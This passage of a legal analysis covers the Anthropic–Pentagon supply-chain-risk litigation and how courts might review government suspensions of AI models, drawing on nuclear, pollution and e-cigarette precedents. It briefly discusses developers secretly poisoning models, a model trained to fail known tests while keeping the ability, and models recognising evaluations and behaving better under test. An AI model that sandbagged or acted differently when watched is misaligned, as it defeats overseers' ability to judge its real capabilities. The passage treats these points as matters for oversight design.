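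| 8 April | DC Circuit | Stay of the section 4713 designation refused, case expedited | 30 |
| 27 August | San Francisco district court | Judgment mostly for Anthropic; seven-day stay refused to the government | 171 |
| 25 September | DC Circuit | Anthropic's petitions denied by two votes to one | 200 |

Both courts were faster than usual. The DC Circuit took less than half its median of 17.1 months for agency cases decided on the merits.

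In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin granted the preliminary injunction but delayed it for seven days. She restored the position as it stood on 27 February, before the directives, and made clear that the Pentagon could still lawfully switch suppliers (Lin, 2026). The government appealed on 2 April but did not request an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the DC Circuit ruled. When Lin issued her final judgment in August, the government asked her to delay the permanent injunction for a week. She refused because the government had complied with the preliminary injunction for five months without identifying any harm.

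Anthropic did worse in Washington, where it filed an emergency motion for a stay on 11 March and the judges denied it on 8 April, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Their order, which The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reproduced, called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and applied the usual stay factors. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. Anthropic had presented evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts, but Lin's injunction already blocked the broader measures, so a stay would have prevented less harm.

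The judges agreed to expedite the case and heard argument on 19 May, 41 days after refusing the stay. The decision took another 129 days. Part of the delay came from parallel proceedings at the Pentagon, which Anthropic had asked on 17 April to rescind the designation. Law360's *DOD Calls Anthropic's Supply Chain Risk Case Premature* reported that the government thought the company had sued too early, and the judges had asked whether there was yet an action they could review. Anthropic replied that its request did not affect the court's jurisdiction, according to MLex's *Anthropic says supply chain risk designation 'fit for decision' on appeal*. The company received the Pentagon's answer by 4 June and filed a second petition, which the court joined to the first. The last supplemental brief arrived on 3 August. A developer challenging an emergency order that the agency has promised to reconsider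 could easily face the same argument and have to file extra briefs.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full DC Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant the rehearing because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

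The section 4713 designation remains in force for now, while Lin's permanent injunction blocks the other designation. Contractors still have to keep Claude out of covered Pentagon work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had to win on only one of the designations. The same would be true of an agency with two overlapping powers over AI models.

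### Which actions counted as final

The San Francisco case also tested how informal a government decision can be and still qualify as final agency action. The government argued that contractors should not have taken Hegseth's post on X literally, because he plainly lacked authority to ban all their business with Anthropic. Lin disagreed, because the head of the department had issued the ban, it took effect immediately, and the post ended "This decision is final." Contractors who ignored it risked losing military work. She added that if a lack of authority prevented a decision from being final, nobody could challenge an agency for exceeding its powers.

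The judge was less sure whether the part of the post that ordered the designation was final by itself, since formal paperwork followed. She did not need to decide. Anthropic also lost its APA claims against five agencies, including the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, because the record did not show that they had finished deciding. The Department of Veterans Affairs, one of the five, had suspended access to Claude "until further guidance is received". An agency that describes a block on a new model as provisional could likewise argue that it has not finished deciding.

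### The security findings

The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memorandum dated 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Michael wrote that the company could disable Claude, or change its behaviour, in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test every replacement before it is installed. The government offered no evidence to the contrary and dropped the claim.

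The government's remaining argument was that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. This argument is stronger than the first because testers can miss behaviour that a developer has hidden. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin found that Anthropic differed only in having lost the Pentagon's trust, mainly because of its questions and public criticism.

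Lin accepted that courts owe the Pentagon great deference when it predicts supply-chain risks, but she found nothing specific to defer to. She read section 3252 as covering covert sabotage by an adversary, not an open disagreement over contract terms. She also found that Hegseth had not properly considered less intrusive measures, and that the wrong official had written the risk assessment, which the Pentagon's rules assign to the under secretary for intelligence. Government lawyers called these errors harmless, but Lin would not assume that a proper assessment would have led to the same decision.

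The DC Circuit reached the opposite result under section 4713. At the hearing, Judges Katsas and Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Katsas, who also wrote the *Changji* decision on export controls, wrote the majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Section 4713 defines supply-chain risk to include the risk that any person may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation. Katsas held that a supplier can do this without a bad motive, and that Anthropic did it by training Claude to refuse certain tasks.

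After that, the government needed much less evidence. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Claude had refused tasks for government users, and a dispute over its use in an overseas operation had left officials unsure how it would behave. Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". HSF Kramer points out that Anthropic had already resolved the refusals. One set occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Lin had found no sign that anyone there was dissatisfied with the fix.

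The difference in wording explains much of the disagreement. In early September the government had told the DC Circuit that the designations were distinct actions under different statutes, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). But the majority's reading is so broad that any major developer could meet this definition, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that Congress had been concerned with threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the label. Frazier (2026) criticises the majority in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. In its rehearing petition, Anthropic complains of "virtually unchecked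 power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

A developer challenging a disapproval would face a similar problem if Congress defined the danger loosely. If a statute covered any model that "could assist" an attack, for example, officials could satisfy it with a weak test result, and a judge applying a deferential standard would have little reason to intervene.

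### Retaliation

In San Francisco, evidence of retaliation shifted part of the burden of proof to the government and let Lin consider a wider range of evidence.

Under the First Amendment test that Lin applied, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same thing even without the speech, not just that it could have or that a reasonable official might have. This test is much harder for an agency to meet than arbitrary-and-capricious review.

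Lin could also look beyond the administrative record, because constitutional claims are not confined to it and judges may admit outside evidence of bad faith. She considered an email that Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, saying they were "very close" to a deal. Two days earlier, he had called the company an unacceptable threat to national security. Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act as an alternative to the designation, which implied that Claude was essential to the military. Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model. Lin found this inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

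In March the judge had written that the record "strongly suggests" the official reasons were a pretext, according to Breaking Defense (2026). By August she considered the evidence clear enough to decide without a trial. The president and Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's politics and "arrogance" in the orders themselves, and Michael's memo listed the company's hostility "through the press" among the reasons for the higher risk.

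The government's strongest argument was that it had punished Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for its opinions. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and lost no federal work until it rejected that term. The timing partly supports this argument, since Hegseth tied his threat to the term in a private meeting two days before Amodei's public refusal. Lin replied that newspapers were already reporting the dispute by then, and that the Pentagon had been happy to work under similar restrictions for two years. She also noted that the Pentagon's own lawyers said it would have feared sabotage even if Anthropic had signed. The DC Circuit majority nevertheless held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a term that the Pentagon considered essential.

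Government lawyers also argued that a buyer has more freedom than a regulator to respond to what its contractors say. Courts allow this, but they weigh the contractor's speech against the government's needs. Lin held that this balancing test did not apply, because a ban on contractors' unrelated private business with Anthropic went far beyond choosing a supplier. She added that the government would have lost under the test anyway. In her March order she had said that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). The government later replied that even if it stopped using Claude, its contractors' systems would still contain it. Lin found no sign of that concern in the memo and noted that ordinary procurement rules already deal with risky subcontractors.

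An agency that banned a model's release would be acting as a regulator, so it could not claim the extra freedom the government has as a buyer. But few developers will have evidence of retaliation as good as Anthropic's. If officials had said nothing in public and written a neutral memo about the reliability of Claude's refusals, Anthropic would have found retaliation very difficult to prove.

### Notice and a chance to respond

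Anthropic sued before it knew the full reasons for its designation. In its brief to the DC Circuit, Anthropic (2026) said it did not receive the determination, dated 3 March, until 19 March. The government filed its response to the stay motion the same day, and Anthropic had until 23 March to reply.

Lin held that this violated due process. The designation had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for government work, so officials should have given it notice and a chance to respond first, unless there was a real emergency. She gave the example of a terrorist group that might move its money if warned of a freeze. Anthropic could do nothing comparable, since the Pentagon decided when to install any new model. Earlier notice might also have changed the outcome, because Michael had misunderstood how Claude works and Anthropic could have corrected him.

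Under section 4713, an agency must normally tell the supplier about a proposed exclusion and give it 30 days to respond. If the agency head finds an urgent national security interest, the agency may act first and complete these steps afterwards. Hegseth made that finding. Anthropic argued in its stay motion that the finding contradicted his requirement that it keep supplying Claude for up to six months. The DC Circuit majority was satisfied that the Pentagon had promptly notified the company and let it contest the decision afterwards.

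Five weeks earlier, the same court had decided a case brought by Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. The court held that, unless there is a specific need for urgency, the Pentagon must notify a company, disclose the unclassified material it plans to use, and allow at least a written reply. Hegseth's formal finding of urgency probably explains why Anthropic fared worse. If courts accept such findings readily, a developer facing an emergency suspension should expect to see the evidence only after its model is offline.

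### *Ralls* and secret evidence

*Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) is the leading DC Circuit decision on what the government must tell a company. In 2012, Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four companies that were developing wind farms in Oregon, in and around airspace the US Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews such purchases for security risks, investigated the deal. President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell the companies. Ralls had answered the committee's questions, but officials had never explained what worried them or shown it any evidence.

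Congress had barred courts from reviewing the president's decision in such cases. The DC Circuit held that Ralls could still challenge the procedure, and that officials had taken its property without due process. The officials had to tell Ralls about the official action, give it the unclassified evidence behind the decision, and let it rebut that evidence, but they could keep the classified evidence secret. The court did not consider whether the wind farms were dangerous. It sent the case back for a fair procedure without cancelling the president's order. Henderson, who dissented in Anthropic's case twelve years later, wrote the opinion.

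The government had also argued that Ralls gave up its rights by completing the purchase without first asking the committee for clearance. The court rejected this argument, which should help a developer that releases a model without going through a voluntary federal review, because the developer would by then have customers and contracts to protect. A developer whose first application for approval is still pending has a weaker claim, because due process protects an expected benefit only if the law entitles the applicant to it.

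### Classified tests of a model

Suppose the National Security Agency tests a model's hacking ability under the framework that the president ordered in June, and another agency then suspends the model because of the classified results. Under *Ralls*, the developer could see the suspension order and any unclassified material the suspending agency relied on, including unclassified parts of the test report, and could respond with its own tests. If the whole report were classified, the developer might learn little more than that its model had failed.

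That would make it very hard for the developer to reply effectively. The developer needs to know which version the testers used, whether the safeguards were on, what tools the model had, and how often it succeeded. Any of these details could reveal a mistake, such as testing an early version that the developer has since replaced. Judges could read the full report in private, but they would probably miss such a mistake without technical help. Michael's claim about Claude failed because Anthropic's engineers could see and answer it. The government later filed the entire San Francisco record publicly, so none of that material was too secret to disclose.

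Officials have good reasons to keep parts of a test secret. The report might describe unpatched flaws in military networks, and a developer that knew the exact tasks could train its model to fail them while leaving the underlying ability intact. Neither justifies withholding the model version, test conditions or overall scores. *Ralls* does not require the government to provide an unclassified summary containing those details, but Congress could.

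Congress could also let the developer's lawyers and engineers read the full report if they hold security clearances. Anthropic already had a Top Secret facility clearance from the Pentagon, so it could handle such material. But a clearance does not create a right to see particular evidence, and under section 1327 the judges could not have shared it even with cleared lawyers. A court-appointed expert with a clearance could read the report instead, but would be less useful because the expert would not know the model as well as its developer.

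It remains uncertain whether an agency can rely mainly on evidence the company never sees. Section 1327 appears to allow this for supply-chain orders. But in a 2010 case about an Iranian opposition group, the DC Circuit noted that its earlier rulings on terrorist designations had not settled whether due process permits it. A suspension based almost entirely on a classified model test would raise that question directly. Even if the developer won, the court might not lift the suspension immediately. In *Hesai*, as in *Ralls*, the judges left the government's decision in force while officials provided the missing procedure. Lin cancelled Anthropic's section 3252 designation outright because she had also found that it violated the statute.

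## How courts judge technical predictions: the nuclear waste case of 1983

In the Anthropic cases, the government asked judges to defer to its predictions because they concerned national security. Agencies that regulate reactors, pollution or medicines seek deference because they understand the science and judges usually do not. An agency that suspended an AI model over a failed safety test could make both arguments, and it could make the scientific one even if the case involved nothing secret or military. The leading authority for the scientific argument is *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), in which the Supreme Court upheld a prediction that buried nuclear waste would stay in place.

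### The zero-release assumption

Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must consider the environmental effects of each reactor it licenses. Every reactor adds to the same national stock of waste, so the commission calculated the effects of the fuel cycle once and put them in a table for its licensing boards to use. The commission assumed that no long-lived waste would escape after burial. In 1974 its staff based this assumption on a belief that someone would develop the necessary technology. By 1979 the commission predicted more specifically that the government would seal the waste in a bed of salt several hundred metres down, and that the salt would hold it.

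The commission admitted that it might be wrong, because water could enter the repository through a geological fault, after a meteor strike or because people dug there, and carry dissolved waste back to the surface. It thought this unlikely, partly because salt tends to close up some kinds of breach, and its staff had modelled a leak and found the consequences small. It described the evidence that a suitable site existed as "tentative but favorable". It pointed out that the table was too pessimistic elsewhere, since it counted all the radioactive gas in the spent fuel as escaping before the repository was sealed. But it would not let licensing boards weigh the remaining uncertainty for each plant.

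The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged each version of the rule. The DC Circuit struck down part of the first one because it thought the commission's procedures were inadequate. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Vermont Yankee* (1978), holding that courts generally may not make agencies follow procedures beyond those the law requires. In 1982 a divided panel of the DC Circuit rejected the rule again, this time on its substance. The judges said that if the commission meant that buried waste posed no significant risk, it had made an obvious error, because it had admitted the uncertainty. If the commission had used the zero only to keep licensing boards from considering the subject, then the boards could never count the risk against a reactor, even though nobody had found it to be insignificant.

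The Supreme Court reversed the DC Circuit again, by eight votes to none. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed that an agency must let significant risks influence its decisions, but she thought the commission had done so. It had considered the uncertainty once, for all reactors, and decided it was too small to change the outcome for any of them. She found that decision reasonable for three reasons. The table had a limited purpose, since the disposal method and site would be chosen in separate programmes. The zero was a single line in a table that overstated the harm elsewhere. And the commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where a court "must generally be at its most deferential".

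Agencies can use the last reason most widely, but the others limit how far the case helps a regulator of AI. The commission's zero-release assumption decided very little by itself, whereas an agency that suspends a model over one alarming test result bases its whole decision on that result. The environmental group also never disputed that safe storage was the more likely outcome. It objected to how the commission used the prediction, while a developer would usually dispute the prediction itself.

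### Should judges study the science?

The commission used an uncertain prediction to let reactors go ahead. In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the DC Circuit had already allowed an agency to restrict a product on uncertain evidence, which is closer to suspending an AI model. Congress had authorized the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to control fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol over five years. A three-judge panel set the order aside, but the full court reinstated it, five to four.

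The evidence was mixed. A study of seven cities found no significant link between the lead in a city's air and the lead in its residents' blood. The EPA gave this little weight because the residents' diets, another major source of lead, probably differed from city to city. Within each metropolitan area, where diets were more likely to be alike, city residents had more lead in their blood than suburban residents. Another study found that women who lived less than four metres from a busy road had about a third more lead in their blood than women who lived at least 38 metres away. Prisoners who volunteered to breathe air with a very high lead content for 18 weeks developed blood lead levels close to the one the EPA regarded as a warning sign.

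Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote for the majority that the EPA did not need one decisive study. It could draw conclusions from incomplete data and suspected relationships, though not from "hunches or wild guesses". He conceded that the same record of more than 10,000 pages might have supported a decision not to regulate lead. Judge Malcolm Wilkey, dissenting with two colleagues, pointed out that every other federal department that commented on the EPA's earlier health papers had rejected its conclusions. This did not change the outcome, so showing that another agency's scientists consider a model safe probably would not help its developer much.

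Two judges in the majority disagreed about how a court should handle such a record. David Bazelon thought that "technically illiterate judges" were dangerously unreliable reviewers of scientific evidence. He wanted courts to concentrate on procedure, so that agencies would have to expose their reasoning to scientists and the public before deciding. Harold Leventhal replied that courts should show restraint but not abdicate their role, because Congress gives agencies broad powers on the understanding that courts will check how they use them. He argued that judges could learn enough to tell whether a decision was rational, as they do in patent cases.

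In reviewing the suspension of an AI model, Bazelon would have asked whether the agency disclosed its test conditions, let the developer respond and addressed the response. Leventhal would have asked the same questions and then read enough of the test logs to see whether the agency's conclusion followed. Bazelon's method is quicker and better suited to an emergency, and it would have exposed the main weakness of the June export order, which was that Anthropic received only verbal evidence. But *Vermont Yankee* greatly restricted that method in 1978. A judge cannot create a right to rerun a test or question the people who conducted it, so Congress would have to provide one. *Vermont Yankee Revisited* (McChesney, 1983) identifies Bazelon as the judge who faulted the commission in the nuclear waste decision that O'Connor's opinion for the Supreme Court reversed.

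Leventhal's method is closer to what courts do now, and it takes time. Wright wrote that judges must work harder to understand the evidence as a case becomes more technical, even though they may not replace the agency's conclusion with their own. A court with only days to rule may defer to the agency because it has no time to study the evidence.

Haste can damage the agency's work too. In October 1973, after the EPA had deliberated for nearly three years, the DC Circuit gave it 30 days to finish its decision on lead. Judge George MacKinnon, who dissented, blamed that deadline for the flaws he saw in the regulations. Bazelon also suggested that the deadline might explain why the record was unclear about when the EPA had received each new study and whether the public could comment on it. Congress should expect similar gaps if it gives an agency a few weeks to justify an emergency suspension.

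### When an agency loses

The Supreme Court decided *State Farm*, its best-known ruling against an agency on a technical question, 18 days after *Baltimore Gas*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had required new cars to have airbags or automatic seatbelts. It withdrew the requirement in 1981 because manufacturers planned to install belts that people could detach, so the safety benefits were uncertain. The justices unanimously held that the agency should have considered requiring airbags alone. Five of them also rejected its reasoning about the belts. They said an agency may act on uncertain evidence but must explain why that evidence supports its choice, and that citing "substantial uncertainty" is not enough. O'Connor was one of four justices who thought the agency had adequately explained its view of the belts, so even judges who accept the same principle can disagree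 about how much explanation it requires.

In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court applied this requirement to a request for a stay. The EPA had written a plan to reduce ozone pollution that drifts across state lines, based on which controls were cost-effective across 23 states. Other courts then temporarily removed about a dozen of those states from the plan. The justices voted five to four to suspend the plan for the companies and states that had challenged it, because the EPA had probably not explained why the same controls still made sense for a smaller group. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote in dissent that the number of states probably did not affect the calculation, and that nobody had raised the objection clearly enough while the EPA was writing the plan.

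The case shows that an unanswered technical objection can sometimes win interim relief, which developers will usually find hard to get. Suppose an agency tests a model in March, the developer strengthens its safeguards in April, and the agency suspends the model in May without mentioning the change. The developer could argue that the agency failed to explain why the March result still mattered. Barrett's dissent gives developers a reason to raise such objections in writing before the agency decides, if there is time.

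### What *Loper Bright* changed

These cases concern an agency's evidence and reasoning, while *Loper Bright* concerned an agency's reading of the law. Fishing companies had challenged a rule that made them pay for government-required observers on their boats. The Supreme Court's decision ended the deference that courts had given to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes for 40 years under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984).

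Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in the same decision that the APA still requires courts to review an agency's fact-finding and policymaking deferentially. Congress can also give an agency discretion over a term's meaning, either by telling the agency to define it or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The judge then decides the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency reasoned sensibly within them.

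In *Ethyl*, the DC Circuit gave "great deference" to the EPA's view that lead "will endanger" health if it presents a significant risk of harm. After *Loper Bright*, a court would have to interpret those words independently. It might well agree with the EPA, because Wright also relied on the ordinary meaning of "endanger" and on neighbouring parts of the statute. *Loper Bright* did not change how a court would treat the blood studies.

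The Supreme Court again distinguished questions of law from technical judgements in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah, after producing an environmental statement of more than 3,600 pages. The DC Circuit cancelled the approval because the board had not fully analysed the extra drilling and refining that the railway would make possible. No justice voted to uphold that ruling. NEPA requires a "detailed" statement, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, said that courts decide what "detailed" means as a question of law. But he treated whether this particular statement was detailed enough as a mainly factual question, because it depended on the agency's scientific and predictive judgements. Courts should accept those judgements if they fall "within a broad zone of reasonableness".

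Supporters of *Seven County* see no conflict with *Loper Bright*. The Federalist Society's *Supreme Court Unanimous Ruling in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* describes the two cases as complementary, with courts deciding what statutes mean and agencies leading on technical questions. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Seven County v. Eagle County* notes that Kavanaugh cited *Baltimore Gas* as "black-letter administrative law", so the 1983 decision remains good authority.

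The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case is more critical. It argues that the Court could just as easily have decided for itself what a "detailed" statement must contain, and that it explained in only a few sentences why it treated the matter as one of discretion. Since *Loper Bright*, an agency gets no deference when it interprets a statute but a great deal when it exercises discretion the statute gives it. A court that is free to choose between these categories can therefore choose how much deference an agency receives, one statute at a time. The comment proposes that courts settle which kinds of statutory language give agencies discretion and then apply the answer consistently. Courts have not yet done this, so it is hard for a developer to predict how a judge will treat the key words of a new AI law.

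Government lawyers would cite *Seven County* in a dispute over an AI model, but the analogy is imperfect. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) links the Court's deference to its view of NEPA as a purely procedural law. NEPA requires an agency to write a report but does not dictate its decision. A law that authorized officials to ban a dangerous model would set a condition for the ban, and a court would have to check whether the agency had met it. Under the Court's more general test, a final decision must still be "reasonable and reasonably explained" (quoted in Legal Planet's *Implications of the Seven County Decision*, 2025).

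### Would "substantial evidence" be stricter?

Members of Congress who want courts to examine an agency's facts more closely might require "substantial evidence". In the DC Circuit, that phrase alone would probably change little, because of *Association of Data Processing Service Organizations v. Board of Governors* (1984). The Federal Reserve had allowed Citicorp to sell data-processing services after a formal hearing, and had issued a general rule letting other bank holding companies do the same. The APA requires substantial evidence for decisions made after a formal hearing, while courts normally review rules under the arbitrary-and-capricious test.

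Then-Judge Antonin Scalia treated the "substantial evidence" and "arbitrary" tests as equally demanding because he could not imagine a finding that lacked substantial evidence and yet was not arbitrary. If the tests differed, he added, a decision about one bank would need stronger evidence than a rule governing every bank. He acknowledged that Congress could use "substantial evidence" to mean something stricter in a particular statute, and another appeals court had held that it did so in a consumer-safety law. But he was reluctant to assume that Congress had done so.

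A formal hearing's closed record could matter more to a developer than the standard of review, because the record of an informal decision may include crucial material that the company has never seen. An emergency suspension would probably be informal, so a developer lobbying Congress would gain more from a right to see and answer the test results than from the words "substantial evidence".

### One disapproval in four parts

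Courts treat law, facts, predictions and policy differently, so a single disapproval can face several levels of scrutiny. In a hypothetical case, a statute lets an agency suspend a model that poses "an imminent threat to public health" if the threat outweighs the model's benefits. The agency gives a model 200 written questions about troubleshooting virus experiments. The model answers 130 correctly, while specialists answer 70 correctly on average. The agency concludes that the model could help an untrained person produce a dangerous virus within a year, and that this risk outweighs the model's value to medical researchers.

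The meaning of "imminent" is a question of law. The agency reads it as "within a year of release", and the developer says it means days or weeks. After *Loper Bright*, the judge would decide independently, using the ordinary meaning of the word and the rest of the statute. The developer would have a good chance, because a year is a long time for something imminent. Its chances would fall if Congress had written "in the agency's judgement". The agency might also cite *Seven County* to argue that the judge should define the word but let officials decide whether this particular threat qualifies.

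The score of 130 is a finding of fact. O'Connor distinguished scientific predictions from "simple findings of fact", so the agency gets no extra deference on the score under *Baltimore Gas*. The judge would ask whether a reasonable person could accept the figure on this record. The developer could challenge it by showing that the agency had tested a different version of the model or marked the answers against a faulty key, which are mistakes a judge can understand without learning virology.

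A court would defer most to the agency's inference that the score means an untrained person could produce a virus. The developer would argue that answering written questions is very different from laboratory work, which also requires materials, equipment and manual skill. The agency could reply that beginners usually fail because they cannot diagnose their mistakes, and that the model is good at diagnosing them. If the agency explained this and acknowledged the gaps in the evidence, a court would probably uphold the prediction even if many scientists disagreed. But if the agency ignored a trial submitted by the developer in which beginners with the model did no better than those without it, the prediction would be vulnerable under *State Farm*.

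Weighing the threat against the benefits is a policy judgement, which the court would also review under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard. Judges would ask whether the agency had considered the benefits at all, as the statute requires, and whether it had looked at obvious alternatives, but they would not decide how much medical research is worth a given risk of an epidemic. Just as the highway agency had to consider requiring airbags alone, this agency would probably have to explain why it could not let the model keep running with questions about viruses blocked.

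The agency needs all four parts to justify the suspension, so the developer needs to defeat only one. But a court may overlook an error that made no difference, an issue the Supreme Court considered in the e-cigarette case *FDA v. Wages and White Lion* (2025). If the developer wins on the score or the inference, the agency might just suspend the model again with better reasoning, whereas a ruling that "imminent" means weeks could prevent another suspension based on the same prediction.

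### Are AI tests good enough to deserve deference?

The argument for deferring to the agency's inference is that someone must act before the evidence is complete, and Congress gave that job to the agency. If judges required proof that a model could cause an epidemic, a dangerous model might stay available until somebody used it to start one. Wright made a similar point about lead in 1976, when he wrote that waiting for certainty would defeat a law meant to prevent harm.

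Developers can answer that the nuclear commission had geological data, modelling and years of public proceedings to draw on, while the people who test AI models still disagree about what their tests measure. Research published in 2025 supports this objection. In *Measuring What Matters*, Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing language models, and found that only 16% used statistical methods to make the comparisons. The evaluation group METR gave an AI agent 18 real software tasks. The agent's code passed the automated tests on 38% of them, but METR's staff read the code and found that none of it was ready to use without changes.

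The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025), a close counterpart to the virology example, asks difficult questions about laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialities. These scores are good evidence of the model's knowledge, but the study did not test whether a beginner could use the model to complete an experiment.

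Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could often distinguish a test from ordinary use, though less reliably than people could. A model that recognizes a test might behave better than it would with real users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, also warned that tests before release do not reliably predict how models will perform in the world. The weakness of these tests is therefore a poor argument that a particular model is safe, and an agency could reasonably treat it as a reason for caution.

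They do not remove the legal basis for deference either, because *Baltimore Gas* calls for the most deference where the science is least settled. Taken alone, that rule would reward an agency for knowing less. Disclosure is the safeguard. O'Connor upheld the zero-release assumption partly because the commission had set out the uncertainties and explained why it went ahead. An agency that suspended a model without publishing its test conditions, the number of runs or the method's known weaknesses would have a much weaker claim to deference.

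An agency can also often rerun a test of an AI model within days, using settings that the developer has had a chance to criticize. The evidence in the older cases could not be checked this way, because nobody could wait thousands of years to see whether the salt would contain the waste, and scientists could not ethically poison people to measure the effects of lead. A judge who doubted a model's score could send the case back for a new test on a short deadline and leave the suspension in force in the meantime. Deferring to the agency on the score is therefore hard to justify when the developer has identified a specific flaw.

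Rerunning tests cannot settle what criminals would do with the model, so the agency will still need some latitude on that prediction. The amount should depend on who made the prediction. O'Connor's reasoning covered predictions within an agency's "area of special expertise", and the nuclear commission's own staff had studied waste storage for years. If a department with no experience testing models suspended one without consulting anyone with that experience, the developer could fairly argue that *Baltimore Gas* did not apply.

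## Refused product approvals: the e-cigarette cases, 2021 to 2025

Under *Baltimore Gas*, courts defer to the kind of scientific expertise that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has, so a company whose product it refuses will rarely win by attacking its science. When the FDA refused more than a million flavoured e-cigarette products in 2021, the makers mostly challenged how it had reached its decisions. They said that after the application deadline, when it was too late to start new studies, the FDA had changed its mind about what evidence it wanted.

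If Congress required approval for AI models, an agency might face a rush of applications for models already in use while it was still working out how to test them. The FDA was in much the same position with e-cigarettes.

### The approval test

Under the Tobacco Control Act of 2009, a company needs FDA authorization to sell any tobacco product that was not on the US market on 15 February 2007. The FDA must refuse authorization unless the applicant shows that the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". Officials weigh the chance that the product will help tobacco users stop against the chance that it will lead others to start. The Act does not specify how many smokers must quit to offset each teenager who starts using nicotine. Applicants can rely on "well-controlled investigations" or on other valid scientific evidence that the FDA considers sufficient. Because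 the applicant carries the burden of proof, the FDA can refuse a product without proving that it is harmful.

The FDA brought e-cigarettes under the Act in 2016. Nearly all of them were too new to be exempt, so selling them became illegal, but the agency delayed enforcement to give makers time to apply for authorization. A federal court set a deadline of 9 September 2020, and more than 500 companies applied to sell over 6.5 million products. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), the FDA's first wave of refusals went to 320 applicants and covered about 1.2 million products. By May 2026, the FDA had authorized 45 e-cigarette products, according to the Fifth Circuit's *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026).

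The FDA was also slow. The Act gives it 180 days to decide an application, but it took about a year to refuse the two companies in *Wages* and more than three years to refuse NicQuid, another maker of flavoured liquids. Companies could sell their products in the meantime only because the FDA chose not to enforce the law against them. A developer with an unreleased model would have to wait, or sue under the APA to make the agency decide.

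### The review clause

A company has 30 days to challenge a refusal in court. The review clause, section 387l of Title 21, appears in the FDA's *Section 912 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*. It allows a challenge in the DC Circuit or in the federal appeals court for the area where the challenger lives or has its principal place of business. The judges apply the APA's arbitrary-and-capricious standard and may grant interim relief. The FDA must give its reasons in writing and file a record that includes all the information it received about the application. The clause sets no deadline for the court to rule.

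The older clause for drugs, section 355(h) of the same title, gives the company 60 days to appeal and a similar choice of courts. The FDA's findings of fact are conclusive if substantial evidence supports them. In the DC Circuit that probably makes little difference, because the court treats the two standards as equally demanding. Two other features of the drug statute would matter more to an AI developer. The FDA must offer the applicant a hearing before it refuses a drug, and the court can order the agency to take material new evidence if the company had a good reason for not producing it sooner.

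In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, e-cigarette makers cited a study finding that high-school students' use of devices compatible with bottled liquids had fallen between 2020 and 2021. The justices would not consider it, partly because it was published after the companies applied and was not in the administrative record. An AI developer would often have new evidence outside the record too, because it would keep testing its model while the case was pending.

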